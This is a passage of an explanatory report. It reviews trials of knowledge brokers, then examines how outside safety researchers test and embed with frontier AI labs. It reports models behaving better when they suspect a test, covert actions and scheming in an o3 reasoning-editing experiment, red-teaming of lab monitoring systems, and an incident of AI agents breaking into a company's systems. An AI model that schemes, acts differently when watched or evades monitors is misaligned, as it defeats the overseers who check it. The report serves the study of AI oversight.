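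*Building capacity for evidence utilisation in Victorian local governments* (Armstrong, Waters and colleagues, 2013), a set of conference slides, gives the main results without significance tests. Afterwards, 67 per cent of respondents in the broker group said they had had access to the summaries, against 29 per cent in the comparison group, even though the summaries were meant for both. So the broker seems to have made people aware of material they could already use. When asked whether they had used the summaries in local decisions, the broker group averaged 3.6 and the comparison group 1.9 on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), so even the broker group's average was on the "disagree" side of the scale.

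With 14 councils in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.06 standard deviations or more, and the team called it underpowered. Staff turnover weakened it further, as only 30 of the 62 people in contact with the broker at the start were still there at the end. The trial's registry entry, *A cluster randomised controlled trial to assess the effectiveness of knowledge translation* (Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry, 2009), was last updated in December 2015 and lists a protocol and a survey but no results paper.

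A larger trial in Australia and New Zealand dealt with how hospital managers allocate weekend work by physiotherapists, occupational therapists and similar staff. Research suggests that extra weekend therapy shortens stays in rehabilitation units by more than two days, while the benefit on general medical and surgical wards is less clear. Yet hospitals often provide more weekend therapy on the general wards. Sarkies, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination for influencing healthcare resource allocation*, tried to get managers to reverse this. They randomised 45 hospitals or hospital networks, containing 833 wards, for a year. Fifteen carried on as usual, 16 were assigned written recommendations, and 14 were assigned the recommendations and a broker, who held group webinars and followed up by telephone and email.

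No organisation in the broker group or the usual-practice group moved even partly into line with the recommendations, while three that received only the document moved partly into line. The estimates for whole organisations were too imprecise to be useful. The estimate for the broker against usual practice was 1.24, with a confidence interval from about −7,000 to +7,000. At ward level the interval was much narrower, but the broker still made no significant difference. Sarkies and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant effect to low statistical power, because a network that made one staffing decision for several hospitals counted as one unit. They are right that the trial can't rule out a modest effect, but it isn't encouraging that no organisation in the broker group changed.

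Managers may also have been reluctant to follow the recommendations, because moving therapists off acute wards at weekends means telling doctors and patients there that a service is ending. A broker on a webinar can explain the evidence but has no authority to protect a manager from the resulting complaints.

The most precise trial came from Ontario. Minian, Ahad and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of generic emails versus a remote knowledge broker*, studied 123 primary care teams that helped patients stop smoking. Smokers with depression find it harder to quit, and adding help with mood can raise their chances. The programme's computer system screened patients for depression and prompted staff to offer those affected a self-help guide. For some teams, a broker gave the person running the programme personal support by telephone and email. The others got a generic email every month.

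Staff recorded each patient's answer in the computer system, so the result did not depend on recall. In the broker group 29 per cent of eligible patients (437 of 1,486) accepted the guide, against 27 per cent (345 of 1,277) in the email group. The difference was not significant in the adjusted analysis, and six months later patients in the two groups were about equally likely to have stopped smoking. The emails cost less. Minian and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 6 percentage points. A rough confidence interval around the 2-point gap runs from about 1 point worse to 6 points better, but it ignores the similarity between patients of the same team, so the true interval is wider. A broker might therefore raise acceptance by a few points, but a large improvement is unlikely.

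Both groups received automatic prompts when making decisions, and the researchers had invited all the teams to webinars on the subject before the trial. The result applies best to organisations that already have such support. In organisations without it, both a broker and an email have more room to help.

The table summarises the four trials. The detectable differences, in standard deviations, come from the formula above and the number of organisations each team randomised.

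| Trial | Organisations per group | What the broker competed with | Result for uptake | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbins and colleagues, Canada | 36 | Registry, or registry and emails | No overall gain | 0.66 standard deviations |
| Armstrong and colleagues, Australia | 14 | Evidence summaries | More access to summaries, use uncertain | 1.06 standard deviations |
| Sarkies and colleagues, Australia and New Zealand | 14 to 16 | Written recommendations, or usual practice | No broker organisation changed | About 1.0 standard deviations |
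| Minian and colleagues, Ontario | About 61 | Monthly emails | 29 against 27 per cent of patients | 6 percentage points, as planned |

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for trials of teaching methods, has funded trials of similar support in English schools, judging success by pupils' results. *Research Learning Communities* (Rose, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a scheme in which primary school staff discussed research with academics in workshops, then tried to change teaching in their own schools. The trial of 119 schools gave some sign that teachers engaged more with research, but pupils' reading did not improve.

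*The Literacy Octopus* (Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues, 2017) tested much lighter methods in more than 13,000 primary schools. Pupils in schools that received research-based literacy materials, in some cases with invitations to events, did no better than pupils in other schools. Sending materials therefore seems to do little by itself, even though the Canadian message group had looked promising.

Pupils' results are a demanding test of research use, because teachers have to take up the research, apply it well and keep doing so, and the research has to be right for their pupils. A failure at any of these points can leave reading scores flat, so flat scores don't show that the teachers ignored what they had learned.

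### What the reviews add

Reviews can make the evidence on brokers look more extensive than it is. LaRocca, Yost and colleagues (2012), in *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, started with 64,391 titles and included five studies. They concluded that brokering had no significant effect in general but helped organisations that placed little value on evidence. That conclusion rests on the Canadian trial alone. A 2021 overview of reviews, *Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies*, repeats the finding from more than one earlier review, and these also seem to describe the Canadian trial. A manager who reads all of them could easily believe that several studies agree, although the pattern comes from a single trial by one research team.

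LaRocca and colleagues also reported that methods combining several elements improved knowledge but not practice. In one trial, public health workers in Norway who got workshops, newsletters and an information service came to know more about evidence-based public health than colleagues who had only a library service. Simple methods, such as tailored messages, sometimes worked as well as complicated ones.

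Other studies of brokers fit this pattern. *Impact of an organization-wide knowledge translation strategy* reports that knowledge and skills rose significantly in all three Ontario health departments where the brokers worked. The study had no comparison departments, and 28 to 50 per cent of staff answered each survey, so respondents may have been the keener ones. A 2024 review, *The effectiveness of knowledge-sharing techniques and approaches*, covers a 2013 British study that placed researchers with clinical backgrounds in clinical teams. Individuals gained research skills and piloted some findings, but the study found no effect on their colleagues.

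Knowledge brokers can usually show that the people they teach learned something. The evidence that practice then changes is weak, and such change depends on people and rules the brokers don't control.

### Three better-tested relatives

Three other roles share parts of a broker's job and have been tested in many more trials. Those trials help estimate what a broker might achieve, if the differences between the roles are taken into account.

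In an educational outreach visit, a trained person goes to see health professionals where they work and tries to change one specific practice, such as which antibiotic they prescribe. Drug companies use the same technique to sell medicines. *Educational outreach visits* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 69 trials and found that the visits typically increased adherence to the recommended practice by 5.6 percentage points. The gains for prescribing were smaller, at around 4.8 points, but very consistent, while those for other kinds of practice varied much more.

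An outreach visitor delivers a message that somebody else has chosen and then leaves. A broker is supposed to start from the users' questions, keep the relationship going and carry information back to researchers. That flexibility is the main argument for brokers, but it makes their effect harder to measure, because each client may change something different. An organisation with one clear finding and one clear audience probably needs a few outreach visits rather than a permanent broker.

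Local opinion leaders are professionals whose colleagues already turn to them for advice. Researchers identify them, often by asking staff for names, and recruit them to promote a practice. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Local opinion leaders*, reviewed 24 trials and found a typical gain of 10.8 percentage points in how often professionals followed the evidence. The middle half of the results ran from 3.5 to 14.6 points, so some opinion leaders achieved very little.

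These people resemble the gatekeepers whom Allen, Katz and Tushman found in industrial laboratories, because their influence comes from their colleagues' trust, which a job title cannot confer. They rarely have to search for research, because the trial team supplies it. The physiotherapists in Russell and colleagues' study were partly opinion leaders, since they were experienced, keen and already part of the team. The gains in that study may be due as much to these traits as to brokering itself.

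Practice facilitation comes closest to the capacity-building side of a broker's work. A trained facilitator visits a primary care practice repeatedly over months and helps the staff reorganise their work around a guideline, for instance by checking patients' records, setting goals and introducing reminders. Baskerville, Liddy and Hogg (2012) pooled 23 studies covering 1,398 practices in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Practice Facilitation Within Primary Care Settings*. Facilitated practices did better by 0.56 standard deviations on average. There were signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

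A trial the size of the Canadian one, with 29 departments left in each group, would fail to detect an effect of 0.56 about four times in ten. Facilitation worked better when facilitators tailored their help and spent more time on it, and worse when each facilitator served more practices. Dobbins and colleagues came to a similar view of their own broker, who served 30 departments.

Comparing brokers with outreach visitors, opinion leaders and facilitators slightly favors the other roles. Most trials of those roles compared them with usual practice or very little help, and counted specific clinical actions. All four broker trials compared the broker with another way of delivering the same evidence, and two of them measured results with general questions about using research. A broker could be as effective as an outreach visitor and still look worse in these trials. But a funder can't assume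 this and credit brokers with the results of other roles.

### When a broker seems to help

Brokering works best when practitioners already have a finished, usable tool and an on-site colleague has paid time to help them adopt it. This is a narrower job than most descriptions of brokering suggest. The physiotherapy study supports this conclusion directly, though it had no comparison group. The trials of opinion leaders and facilitators support it indirectly, by showing that trusted insiders and sustained practical help can each change what professionals do.

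There is some evidence that a broker can help people who don't know that relevant research exists. The Australian councils with a broker were more than twice as likely to report access to the summaries. But the Ontario trial of smoking programmes suggests that emails and automatic prompts can work nearly as well as a broker, for less money, when users are easy to reach and the request is simple.

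The claim that brokers suit organisations with little interest in research rests on one analysis in one trial. In the physiotherapy study, by contrast, therapists in organisations with a stronger research culture were more likely to take up one of the four tools, though culture made no difference to the other three. The two findings may be compatible, since a broker could be most needed where interest is low and still find the work easier where it is high, but nobody has tested this properly.

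Even skilled brokers achieve less in an unreceptive organisation, which is the starting point of *Creating conditions for effective knowledge brokering* (Burns, Currie and colleagues, 2022), a case study from Australian health care. The hospital trial looks like an example, because the change required managers to move staff between wards and none of the managers with a broker did so.

Given this evidence, a funder would do well to start with a targeted message or a few outreach visits and measure what people do afterwards. If people hardly change what they do because they lack the skills, the confidence or a version of the practice that fits local routines, it makes sense to pay for a broker to work closely with a few teams on one specific change. Nobody can predict from the existing trials whether a new broker will succeed, so the funder should treat the post as an experiment and keep a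 comparison group of teams that don't yet have a broker.

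## Formal liaison roles between outside safety researchers and frontier labs

Frontier labs have formal agreements with outside safety researchers that cover model testing, cooperation with government institutes, joint research projects and, since the autumn of 2026, places for outside assessors inside the company. The labs make these agreements mainly to check or study their models, so any help in putting outside research to use is a by-product. How much the agreements help depends on who pays, what the outsiders can see and for how long, who may publish, and whether anyone at the lab has to act on the findings.

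### Testing models from outside

The simplest arrangement is free use of a lab's products. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered researchers credits for their paid APIs. The researchers pick their own questions and normally publish what they find, and nobody at the lab has to read it. Credits help a group that can't afford thousands of test runs. They would not help the university group with a new way to detect deception, because the API does not return a model's activations.

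A smaller group of testers sees models before release. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4, and the testers use their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined how long the model could work by itself, whether it deceived people or undermined oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work and cyberattacks. OpenAI named three of its outside testers in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, also appear in the later arrangements. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, and Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI models.

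METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units that measure model use. OpenAI gives other testers funding or subsidised computing, and the amount does not depend on their conclusions, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, which is weak evidence. OpenAI reports some of the testers' findings in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The people best placed to act on these findings are those who decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

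Testing of this kind usually gives a lab a result, but the lab does not have to adopt the method that produced it. METR went further in October 2025, when it published its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, for dangerous abilities, together with details of OpenAI's follow-up. More often the lab advises the outsiders, as OpenAI did in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design valid tests of frontier models.

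In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model comes too late. A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot check those. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

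Few organisations can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier labs, listed a lack of technical standards among the problems and noted that its members wanted different things from outside assessments. A method that suits one lab's testing programme may therefore need reworking for another.

### Government institutes

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the two bodies did that summer.

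In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave UK AISI's staff access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the institute could examine others separately. The two teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again.

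UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change its products or how it enforced its policies, and OpenAI also retrained some of the classifiers that screen for misuse. It improved its monitoring by measuring it against attacks the institute had found. CAISI reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

This is the clearest example of instrumental use among the formal arrangements. The account is OpenAI's, but the company also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. It is unknown what OpenAI would have found without the institutes, because the company also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards.

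The usual reasons findings go unused were mostly absent. The institutes delivered each finding in a usable form to people who could fix the fault, and both sides wanted it fixed. A report that a model lies more after a certain kind of training would be harder to act on, because the remedy might delay a product or make it less useful.

OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can go deeper and yield more than one-off evaluations before a release. Facilitators in primary care also did better when they spent more time with a practice. But UK AISI's staff were mainly reporting faults they had found themselves. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the institute's job included bringing in methods from university groups, although a government body with weekly access to a lab's engineers would be well placed to do so.

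### Joint research

In a joint project, the inventors of a method and the lab's staff work on it together and typically publish the result jointly. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI ran such a project on training models against scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate).

One of their experiments, which Apollo describes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), shows what outsiders gain from a lab's cooperation. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. A model that suspects a test can therefore look safer than it is. Outsiders could not have run this experiment through the ordinary interface, which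 does not let them rewrite a model's reasoning.

Based on this and similar work, Apollo calls on labs to give outside evaluators access functionally equivalent to what their own evaluators have, unless a lab can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

Joint research comes close to the ideal that Lomas described, with researchers and users in contact while the work is still going on. If an engineer proposes a shortcut that would spoil a method, the method's inventor can object right away. But the lab's participants may be researchers with no power over how the company trains its next product, so even after a successful paper, someone may still have to persuade the training team to use the results. Labs also choose partners whose questions already interest them, so a group with an unwelcome finding or no contact at the company is unlikely to get a joint project.

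### The move inside the labs

Embedded evaluation developed from shorter visits. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. Employees of METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses, and as with UK AISI's tests, each company's monitoring staff could use the results directly.

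In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. Reuters reported in October that the planned two days on site became six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

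Three people worked for six days, or 18 working days in total, not counting the work they did elsewhere. There was far too much material for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

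In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he committed the company to taking in outside evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings without the lab's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement whose four measures include independent evaluation. The accord did not specify how evaluators should work, so the labs and the evaluators had to negotiate the details.

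### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. They must have expertise in testing frontier models and be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company.

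How much an evaluator can see and publish depends on their access tier. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms of METR's access.

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate one narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic issued in August.
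- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact some material, and the evaluators may dispute the redactions in public.
- In the top tier, they have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. METR was the only member in October.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions within narrow limits. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

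Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a regulator can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade.

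In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A month later, Faculty's work was still at an early stage, and it had less access and fewer rights to publish than METR. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization has a separate task.

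Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has divided the question into four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

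METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, which are more fully documented than those of the other liaison arrangements. Staff approved by OpenAI will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, read the models'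 raw reasoning, and run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor OpenAI's training runs, track down unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developers' intentions.

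The table compares the main arrangements at the two labs.

| Assessor | Size or length | Access | Publication | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | About that of the lab's risk assessment teams | No veto, narrow redactions that METR may dispute | The public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | What that review needs | Anthropic must approve | The public and Anthropic |
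| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with confidential material redacted | The public |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential material | The public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Own report, without results on unreleased models | The public, with a full version for a board committee |
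| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site | Internal models and systems during training | Findings as the work proceeds | OpenAI's researchers |

### Who controls the findings

The two labs had at first wanted more control than they eventually announced. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

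The labs have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But information about how a lab trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk, so a rule that protects the secret can also hide the evidence.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a September open letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. The Hugging Face investigation gives her remark some support. METR and Redwood acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents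 had affected their judgement when they wrote and redacted the report.

In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce must show OpenAI its report in advance, and OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the removals weakened its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management and will receive the unredacted findings.

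Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule lets OpenAI keep awkward remarks out of Apollo's reports, at least for a while. It might also make employees more willing to talk, since a careless remark won't go straight into a report, but they may worry more about what their managers hear than about what Apollo publishes.

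### Who pays

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace. METR also takes no compensation for its evaluations, which it can afford because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A small university group could not easily send six people to work at a lab on the same terms.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, while its talks with non-profits were about pilots that the non-profits would fund themselves, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The evaluators had argued in their open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has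 no settled standards for funding, access or reporting.

Who pays matters less for a broker than for an evaluator. A hospital can pay its own knowledge broker because the broker's job is to help the hospital. An evaluator's job is to tell other people whether to trust the company, and those people have good reason to ask who paid for the advice. A liaison role that combines both jobs has to meet the stricter standard for evaluators, which may mean giving up funding from the company, the easiest source.

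### Whether OpenAI's pilot is what Altman promised

Several safety researchers objected to the narrowness of OpenAI's pilot as soon as the company announced it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

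Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, called the four organisations good choices and the work valuable, but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He pointed out that the engagements are short and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI noted that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also described the pilot as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. Mother Jones made a similar case and disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

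Some of these critics have a grievance or a legal dispute with the company, but Transluce does not depend on them, and it says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The charge seems right on that narrow point. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

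ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also presented the pilot as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls for less than Altman promised, so the pilot could satisfy it and still fall short of his pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. If that assessment goes ahead on employee-like terms, the pilot will look more like a first step than a retreat.

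### Evaluators are not brokers

Embedded evaluators mainly judge a lab for people outside it. Anthropic's stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Closing the know-do gap means moving knowledge the other way, from outside researchers into the lab's practice. In Gould and Fernandez's terms, METR is a liaison when it carries a fact about Anthropic's models to the public, because it belongs to neither group. To do the kind of brokering this problem needs, it would have to carry a university's method to Anthropic's training team.

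The access that outside evaluators have to a lab could also help them act as liaisons. An evaluator who can see which tests a lab runs, and where those tests fail, knows what outside research the lab could use, which other outsiders usually have to guess. But the evaluator may not be free to share this, and also has a deadline for a report.

Bornbaum and colleagues found ten activities among health brokers. Of these, the arrangements cover collecting information far better than changing practice. The matching below is the author's own, based on the announced terms.

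| Arrangement | Brokering activities it comes closest to | Who carries an outside method into the lab's routine |
|---|---|---|
| Credits and early access for testers | Obtaining information | Nobody in particular |
| Government institute testing | Tailored reports, regular communication, evaluating change | Lab engineers, for the faults the institute reports |
| Joint research | Collaboration, developing skills | The lab's researchers on the project, if they choose to |
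| METR at Anthropic | Obtaining information, contact with staff | Nobody in particular |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Obtaining information, tailored reports | Nobody in particular |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tailored products, facilitating change | Goodfire, for its own software |

Embedding also builds less personal contact than it might seem to. The gatekeepers whom Katz and Tushman followed had all been in their project groups for at least two years, while Transluce's team will have six weeks. An engineer who needs permission to speak to an assessor is unlikely to drop by with a half-formed question, and most people do not want to admit mistakes to someone who is writing a report on the company.

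Several rules that protect independence or trade secrets would hamper a broker. Reuters reported that the labs were discussing whether to have employees watch evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Someone who had worked in two labs would bridge one of Burt's structural holes. They could tell each lab which outside methods had succeeded at the other, which is the kind of information the labs want to keep from competitors.

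An evaluator that took up brokering would also have a conflict of interest. If METR persuaded Anthropic to adopt a test and then had to judge whether Anthropic's tests were adequate, it would be assessing its own advice. Financial auditors face restrictions on consulting for their clients for this reason. A lab could avoid the conflict by using different people for the two jobs, or by having the evaluator identify what is missing and someone else find and install a remedy.

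### Goodfire as the nearest case

Goodfire's work looks most like brokering because its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use the findings to make models safer. Goodfire's staff bring in an outside method, apply it to the lab's training runs, and work beside the people who can act on the results. Goodfire's staff can see at once if the software does not suit the lab's systems. Conditions were similar in the physiotherapy study, which had a finished tool and someone on site who knew how to use it.

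But Goodfire promotes its own product, so it has an obvious reason not to tell OpenAI that a rival's is better. A hospital's knowledge broker should be able to recommend a rival's guideline. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If Goodfire succeeds, OpenAI will have adopted one company's interpretability tools. This would be real and possibly important uptake, but a university group with a different method would be no closer to having OpenAI consider its work.

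### An outside test and nobody to take it in

The hypothetical university team with its 300 programming tasks could try each of these routes. Credits would let it run the test on the lab's product and publish the rate of false reports. A government institute might be interested, although its agreements with OpenAI have focused on security and on biological and other national security risks. A joint project would offer the best chance of adapting the test properly, if a researcher at the lab wanted to work on it.

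Transluce's assessment at OpenAI may be the closest match among the embedded arrangements. Its staff will judge how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, and may also run their own tests. If they ran the university's tasks and found that OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, the company would have a reason to want a better test. The university team would still need someone at OpenAI to build the test into training, which is not part of Transluce's task. Transluce also could not publish results from a model that OpenAI uses only internally, so the university team might never learn that its test had worked.

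Under the announced terms, no one at either lab has the job of finding useful outside safety methods, adapting them and reporting back to their inventors. Labs do have staff who manage relations with assessors. Transluce, for example, has a point of contact at OpenAI for disputes about access and redactions. A lab could also have such a person answer every methodological recommendation in writing, either naming the team that will try it or explaining why none will. OpenAI did something like this when it published a follow-up to METR's advice on gpt-oss. The person would need enough standing with the training teams to get answers from them, and enough time to follow up.

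## Hiring, fellowships and informal contact between outside researchers and labs

A lab with nobody assigned to bring in outside methods can still acquire them by hiring people who know them. New hires bring knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which shortcuts ruin a test. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to write down. People also share some of it through fellowships, sabbaticals and private conversations, without any agreement between the organisations.

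### Knowledge that moves with engineers

Much of the evidence comes from the semiconductor industry, where engineers often changed employer and firms patented heavily. A patent lists earlier patents relevant to the invention. If a firm cites a rival's patents more often after hiring one of the rival's engineers, researchers treat the extra citations as a sign that knowledge moved with the engineer.

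Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, tested whether later inventors were unusually likely to cite important semiconductor patents from their own region. Because an industry may be concentrated in one place, this kind of study compares the citing patents with others of similar age and technology. Almeida and Kogut found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. They also followed patent holders who changed firms, and found that these moves influenced how much knowledge passed between firms in the region. Engineers in Silicon Valley could join a rival without moving house, so their knowledge stayed in the area when they changed firms.

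Hiring can also bring in knowledge from further away. Firms tend to look for new ideas close to home and close to the technology they already use. *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility* (Rosenkopf and Almeida, 2003) compares two ways around this, forming alliances with other firms and hiring their inventors. When inventors changed employer, knowledge flowed between the two firms whether or not they were near each other. Both methods were more useful when the firms' technologies were further apart.

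Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, used the patents of engineers who had moved from American to foreign firms to study when hiring transfers knowledge. The hiring firm was more likely to learn from the engineer's former employer when it relied less on its own earlier work, when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core technology.

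If AI companies learn from hiring the way chip makers do, a lab will learn most from new hires in areas where it has few established practices. A researcher with an unfamiliar way of testing models could probably get a small evaluation team to adopt it. Changing how the lab trains its main model would be harder, because training is the core of the business and the lab already has its own way of doing it. Many outside safety methods won't make much difference unless the lab uses them in training.

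Patent citations are a weak proxy for practice, however. Patent examiners add many of them, so the inventors may never have read the patents cited. A citation that the inventors chose shows that they knew of earlier work, but not that the firm uses it in production. It is also uncertain whether hiring causes the citations, since a firm that has decided to enter a field may hire from it and would have cited its patents anyway.

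Safety researchers seldom patent their methods, so anyone tracing their influence would have to count references in papers and safety documents. These counts have the same fault and also miss any method that a training team adopts without citing it.

### Moves into the labs

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak joined OpenAI after co-leading a well-known 2025 position paper on the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. They argued that it gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that companies should preserve it. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

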